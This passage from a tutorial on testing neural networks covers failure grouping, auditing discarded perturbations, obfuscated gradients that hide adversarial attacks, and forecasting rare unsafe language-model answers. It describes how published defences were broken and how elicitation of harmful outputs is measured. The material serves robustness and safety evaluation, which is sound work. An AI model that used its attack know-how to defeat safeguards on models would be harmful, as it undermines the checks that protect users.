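where the p's are the probabilities that the network assigns to the m classes. With two classes, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an uncertainty of 0.18, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5.

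The other score measures how much the selected images differ. A separate network converts each image into a list of numbers, which the method treats as an arrow in space. The score is the squared volume of the shape that the arrows span. For two images with the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1), the score is 1. For (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which point in more similar directions, it is 0.36, and for two identical images it is zero.

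DeepGD uses a genetic algorithm to find sets of images that score well on both uncertainty and diversity. A simpler alternative is a greedy search that discards the images about which the network is confident, then repeatedly adds the image that most increases the diversity score. For failures that the tester has already confirmed, the uncertainty score is unnecessary, and the tester can use diversity alone to choose which ones a developer sees first.

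On five networks and four sets of images, DeepGD found more distinct faults than nine other methods, beating the second best by up to 4 percentage points. The true number of faults in these networks is unknown, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues estimated it by grouping misclassified images with similar visual features. This way of counting may favour DeepGD, because it also selects images for their visual differences.

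#### Giving each group a name

A description such as "the network fails when the vehicle ahead is green" is more useful to a developer than a folder of similar images. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) presents SeFaR, a tool that produces such descriptions. It starts from a requirement, such as "if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the car will not accelerate". An expert also supplies a tree of features that should make no difference. One branch might be the vehicle in front, with its colour and type below it, and individual colours under colour.

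SeFaR then works in rounds:

1. An image-editing model changes one feature, such as the vehicle in front, and leaves the rest of the scene alone.
2. The tool runs the network on the edited images and keeps those that violate the requirement.
3. A second model, which can describe images in words, lists the differences between each failing image and its original.
4. The tool groups descriptions with similar meanings, such as "blue" and "dark blue".
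5. The most common groups become the features to change in the next round.

The last step matters because a feature that many failing images share may not have caused the failures. SeFaR tests whether the colour is the cause by changing only the colour in the next round. It can also find features that the expert did not list, such as teal, which it added to the tree in the driving tests.

Mozumder and colleagues tested SeFaR on simulated driving, a NASA test rover and photographs of Mars. They took 100 images for each requirement and edited each image ten times per feature. These are some of the failure rates for the requirement about the vehicle in front:

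| Feature changed | Tests that failed |
|---|---|
| Colour to green | 39.7% |
| Colour to blue | 11.3% |
| Type to truck | 10.5% |
| Both, to a green truck | 25.5% |

A green truck caused fewer failures than the change to green alone, so the effects of two features do not always add up. Named features can also leave many failures unexplained. When the requirement was not to steer left from the leftmost lane, editing the whole background made about 90 per cent of the tests fail, while the most damaging reported combination of features, the lighting and a traffic-light pole, made 51 per cent fail.

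On average, 16.3 per cent of tests failed. The researchers left out several combinations of requirement and feature for which the first round had found no failures, so the average for all the features they tried would be lower.

Some failures may also be invalid because the edited image no longer meets the condition in the requirement, for example that there is a vehicle ahead. In automatic checks, 93.4 per cent of the edited images still met the condition. If the other 6.6 per cent all counted as failures, they would make up about two-fifths of all failures. The true share is probably smaller, because the researchers inspected samples from the features with the worst scores and found that the condition still held.

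### Does a shorter list lead to better repairs?

Developers usually repair a network by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on the failures with their correct labels. Yuan and colleagues found that whether this helps can depend on how the failures are grouped. For each network, they measured how often each kind of change, applied at random, caused a failure. The highest rate for each network averaged 81.2 per cent across the eight networks before fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning on all the failures, this average rose to 93.0 per cent. When the researchers instead gave each kind of change equal weight in fine-tuning, it fell to 62.3 per cent, and the networks kept their accuracy on ordinary images.

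Ordinary fine-tuning gives every failing image the same weight. If a test produces 900 failures from blur and 100 from rotation, rotation gets only a tenth of the total weight. This is harmful when improving the network on one kind of change makes it worse on the other. Yuan and colleagues found that improving a network on one kind made it worse, on average, on about half of the others. Giving each kind equal weight would make blur and rotation count for half each, however many failures the test found.

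Fahmy and colleagues used HUDD's groups to decide which new images people should label for retraining. Retraining on those images raised accuracy by up to 30.24 percentage points and worked better than the methods they compared it with. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also report that retraining on DeepGD's selections improved networks more than retraining on other methods' selections.

These results support grouping and diverse selection when a program does the retraining. None of the three studies measured whether a shorter list helps developers understand a fault sooner or repair it better. The 18 doctoral students in Yuan and colleagues' study only judged whether pairs of image changes were of the same kind. Mozumder and colleagues did not try to repair the networks they tested.

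The evidence for shrinking individual failures is weaker still. Delta debugging made Mozilla's bugs easier to diagnose and fix, but a programmer can correct a faulty line of code, and a neural network has no line that corresponds to pixels 3 and 6. Suneja, Niu and Zhao and their colleagues did not compare retraining on reduced perturbations with retraining on the full ones. A minimal perturbation is often just large enough to change the label, so training on it might move the decision boundary too little to stop the full perturbation from changing the label too. Until someone tests this, it is safer to show developers the reduced perturbation but retrain on the full one.

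## Checking what the pruning threw away

Pruning by prediction discards perturbations without running them, so it can discard some that would have caused a failure. A tester can estimate how many by running a random sample of the discarded perturbations.

### The audit

Suppose a tester has 1,050,000 candidate perturbations, and each takes 5 seconds to run in a simulator. Running them all would take two months. The pruning rule keeps 50,000, which take about three days and produce 500 failures. The tester can audit the other million as follows:

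1. Decide how many missed failures would be acceptable, before looking at any results.
2. Draw perturbations at random from the whole discard pile, giving each the same chance.
3. Run them exactly like the kept ones, and look for failures at the same level of consequence.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the number of failures in the pile.
5. If the bound is too high, run a larger sample or loosen the pruning rule so that it keeps more perturbations. After loosening the rule, audit the smaller pile with a new sample.

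Step 4 is simple if nothing in the sample fails. If a share p of the pile would fail, the chance of drawing n perturbations without a failure is about (1 − p)^n. This chance drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so the tester can be 95 per cent confident that p is no higher than that. Drug companies use this result, called the rule of three, to put an upper bound on the rate of a side effect that nobody had in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

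An audit of 3,000 runs takes about four hours. If none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent, which still allows about 1,000 failures among one million discarded perturbations. Since testing the kept set found only 500 failures, the pruning rule could have missed two-thirds of the total.

| Failures in 3,000 audit runs | Estimated failures in the pile | 95% upper bound |
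|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 330 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2,600 |
| 10 | 3,300 | 5,700 |

If the audit finds three failures, adding those three to the kept set is not enough, because they represent about a thousand others that were pruned.

Lowering the bound to 100 failures takes 30,000 runs without a failure. To be 95 per cent sure that the pile contains no failures, the tester would have to run 95 per cent of it. Sampling is therefore unsuitable if the tester cannot accept even one missed failure.

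Repeating the audit until it gives a good result also weakens it. Each audit has up to a 5 per cent chance of passing a pile it should reject, so the chance that at least one of five audits does so can reach 23 per cent. A tester who expects to run up to five audits can use 99 per cent confidence for each, which raises the bound from 3/n to 4.6/n.

The rule of three also assumes that the audit would detect a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone reading a report of no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Similarly, an audit that compares only labels cannot detect a steering error that builds up over many frames.

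### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Most pruning methods score each candidate perturbation and discard those below a threshold. If the scores are informative, the discarded perturbations just below the threshold make the network fail more often than the other discarded ones, so it makes sense to sample more of them.

Suppose 100,000 of the million discarded perturbations lie in a band just below the threshold. In this band 1 per cent would fail, compared with 0.01 per cent of the other 900,000. The table compares two ways to spend 3,000 runs:

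| Sample | Runs in the band | Failures expected there | Runs elsewhere | Upper bound elsewhere if none fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 300 | 3 | 2,700 | 1,000 failures |
| Weighted | 2,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 2,700 failures |

Twenty failures show clearly that the threshold is too high, while three could be partly bad luck. However, the weighted sample gives a weaker bound for the rest of the discarded perturbations. The tester should not neglect these, because a bad prediction can put a failure far from the threshold. In the two-neuron network, the gradient estimate predicted no effect for a perturbation that changed the label.

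The tester also has to estimate the failures in each part of the pile separately. Twenty failures in 2,000 runs imply about 1,000 failures in the band. Dividing 20 by all 3,000 runs and applying that rate to the whole pile would give 6,700 failures, about six times the true number.

Moving the whole band into the kept set would add about six days of simulation and find those 1,000 or so failures. The tester would then audit the remaining 900,000 perturbations with a new sample.

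### Why an attacker can still find a failure

A random audit puts an upper bound on how common failures are, but an attacker needs only one. Sutton and colleagues compared random perturbations with deliberate attacks on CIFAR-10. They trained a separate network to distinguish each pair of classes and attacked the test images, typically succeeding on about 90 per cent of them. For each successfully attacked image, they drew 2,000 random perturbations, up to a set multiple of the attack's length.

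| Maximum length of the random perturbations | Attackable images that at least one of them changed to a wrong label |
|---|---|
| 2 times the attack | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 40.57% |

For two networks trained on ImageNet, which has much larger images, the figures at ten times the length were only 1.4 and 2.5 per cent.

More than 99 per cent of the attackable CIFAR-10 images would therefore have passed an audit of 2,000 runs at twice the length. For each of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15 per cent on the failure rate. That bound is valid for random perturbations, but each image had a failure at half the permitted length.

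If tampering is a concern, the tester should also run an optimiser that searches only the discarded perturbations for failures. Any failure it finds shows that the pruning rule is unsafe against an attacker. If it finds none, the discarded set may still contain failures, because optimisers can miss them too.

### Gradients that carry no useful signal

Gradient ranking fails when a network's gradients do not reflect how its output changes. Suppose a network begins by rounding every pixel to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. Every perturbation then has a predicted effect of zero, so the pruning rule discards them all, including those large enough to change the label.

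Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how often this had misled researchers. They examined nine defences published at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. The causes were rounding-like steps, randomness in the network, and very long chains of computation. They replaced the rounding-like steps with smooth approximations when computing gradients, and averaged the gradients of random networks over many draws. With these and similar techniques, they defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

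They also listed five signs of the problem:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the weights succeeds more often than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more perturbations, finds failures that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget hardly raises the success rate.

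The discard-pile audit already covers the random sampling. To check for the second sign, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends attacks that do not use the network's gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applied this check to two neural networks and several kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to training examples. The gradient-free attack was weaker than the gradient-based one on every model except one type of kernel machine, Laplace RFC, so only that type showed signs of misleading gradients.

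A network can pass all five checks and still have misleading gradients, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed with a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. A more direct test is to plant a failure and see whether the method finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this for one image at a time:

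1. They draw some random perturbations well inside the budget and others exactly at its limit.
2. They replace the network's last layer with a new one and train it to tell the two groups apart. The original image belongs to the inside group, so every perturbation drawn at the limit now changes its label.
3. They run the attack on this altered network. If it finds no failure, it is too weak to be trusted on the original network.
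4. They also try about as many random perturbations as the attack used, to check that the planted failures are not too easy to find.

The attacks behind 11 of 13 published defences failed this test.

It also exposed a more recent defence, which combines predictions from several layers of a network for noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that the original evaluation passed only 60 per cent of the time. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, the defended network kept the right label on 62 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. The researchers then averaged the gradients over many random draws and built their attacks on a copy of the network that simply averaged its predictions. These attacks reduced the figure to 11 per cent, measured on 100 images.

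A tester can adapt the planted-failure test to check a pruning rule. For each of 100 images, the tester builds an altered network, adds a planted failure to the list of candidates and checks whether the rule keeps it. If the rule keeps all 100, it probably discards fewer than 3 per cent of failures of this kind. Real failures may be harder to predict, so this test does not replace the audit.

Errors in the test software can also hide failures. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that many attack programs return the last perturbation they tried, even when an earlier one changed the label and the last one did not. This fault affected projected gradient descent in the four most widely used Python attack libraries. It can be detected when the margin falls below zero during a run that the program records as safe. Saving the perturbation with the lowest margin fixes it.

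Zhang and colleagues made the opposite error. A bug in the first version of their attack produced perturbations ten times larger than the budget allowed, which made the defence look weaker than it was. They now save the perturbed images and check them with a separate program.

### One perturbation and one budget at a time

An audit that runs discarded perturbations one at a time cannot find those that are harmful only in combination, as slight fog and slight glare may be. Many audit runs that pass by a small margin are a warning sign. The tester can check for harmful pairs by choosing two discarded perturbations at random, applying them together, and repeating this many times. A thousand discarded perturbations form 499,500 pairs, so if 3,000 random pairs produce no failures, the tester can be about 95% confident that at most about 500 of all the pairs are harmful.

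A perturbation that is harmless at one budget may cause a failure at a slightly larger one. A robustness curve, which plots accuracy against the budget, shows how quickly such failures appear. An attack that looks for the smallest harmful change to each image gives the whole curve at once. Suppose a network labels five images correctly, and the smallest perturbations the attack finds that change their labels have lengths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The measured accuracy is 60 per cent at a budget of 0.3 and 40 per cent at 0.5. The true curve may be lower, because the attack may have missed smaller perturbations.

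Many researchers have reported only one point on this curve. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) examined 22 papers from major conferences and found that 12 gave results for only one budget. Testing under a single norm can also mislead. Scionis and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 model ranked first under L∞ was in the bottom half under the other three norms.

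The tester can rerun the audit sample with the perturbations scaled up, for example to 1.5 and 2 times the budget. A steep drop in accuracy just above the tested budget suggests that the pruned list depends on that exact value. For severity scales, the check should also include milder levels, since some failures occur only there.

### Reusing a pruned list after retraining

Pruning takes time, so a tester may want to reuse the list when developers update the model. But an update can make a safe input vulnerable even if it improves robustness overall. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, using seven CIFAR-10 networks that earlier researchers had trained to resist attacks. They simulated updates by replacing one network with another and running new attacks on both, using 2,000 test images.

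Even when the new network was more robust than the old one, roughly 2 to 6 per cent of all images were ones where the attack had failed on the old network but succeeded on the new one. In one update, 144 images became safe and 126 became vulnerable, so the number on which an attack succeeded fell only from 831 to 813. A tester who had dropped every image that was safe on the old network would have missed all 126.

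Retraining to preserve accuracy on ordinary images can increase the number of newly vulnerable images. Angioni and colleagues tried a method that trains the new network to keep the old one's correct answers on unperturbed images. Over ten updates, it raised the share of newly vulnerable images by an average of 11 percentage points compared with simply replacing the network. Their own method, which is also designed to preserve robustness, lowered the share by only 0.18 points.

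The tester should therefore audit the discarded perturbations again with the new model whenever the weights change. Because an optimiser found these failures, a random sample may miss them, so the tester should also repeat the attack on images that were safe before. The tester also needs to recompute any proofs and harmless directions.

### Rare failures at large scale

A failure rate of one in a million gives about 1,000 failures in a billion uses. An audit of 3,000 runs would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of finding a failure this rare, and bounding the rate at one in a million takes 3 million runs without a failure. Even that bound may be too loose for widely used language models, which answer billions of queries a day.

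Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get an unsafe one the next time. The researchers call the chance of an unsafe answer the query's elicitation probability, p. Their method works as follows:

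1. Estimate p for each query in the test, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to words or by asking the same query many times.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest scores. For each one, calculate the share of all queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of this share against the score.
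5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the highest p is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in a million. If the points lie on a straight line, the logarithm of p shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries. It goes from −6 for the worst of 100 queries to −4 for the worst of 1,000, then to about −2.7 for 10,000 and −1.8 for 100,000. The worst query among 100,000 would get an unsafe answer about once in 60 attempts, although the test itself would probably have produced none.

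Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts of whether models would give harmful information were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large.

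The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, did so in 72 per cent. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they make a model look safer than it is.

The forecasts assume that queries in deployment resemble those in the test, so they do not cover attackers who adapt to the model's answers. They also depend on only ten values, which can vary a lot between tests. The researchers checked the forecasts on deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, so a forecast for billions of queries goes well beyond the evidence.

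The results are a reason not to discard a query after one safe answer. If each of 10,000 discarded queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unsafe answer, running each once gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one unsafe answer. Testers of image networks can use part of this idea by recording the margin of every audit run as well as whether it failed. Many margins just above zero suggest that a larger sample would contain failures. But Jones and colleagues did not test their formula on margins, so it should not replace the bound from the audit.

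### What a test report should state

Readers can judge a pruned test only if they know what the tester discarded and how well the tester checked it. The report should state:

- the candidate set, including the inputs, the types of perturbation, the norm or severity scale, every budget tested and the number of candidates
- the level of consequence that counts as a failure
- the pruning rule, its threshold, the exact version of the model and the number of perturbations discarded, with those removed by proof listed separately
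- the size of the audit, how the tester drew the sample, the number of failures, the upper bound and its confidence level
- any earlier audits that led to a change in the pruning rule, and the results of any attack on the discard pile.

In the simulator example, the tester would report running 150,000 of the 1,050,000 candidates after widening the kept set. They would also mention the weighted audit that prompted the change, which found 20 failures in 3,000 runs. If a new random sample of 4,600 from the remaining 900,000 contained no failures, they would report with 99 per cent confidence that the pruning had missed at most 900 failures.
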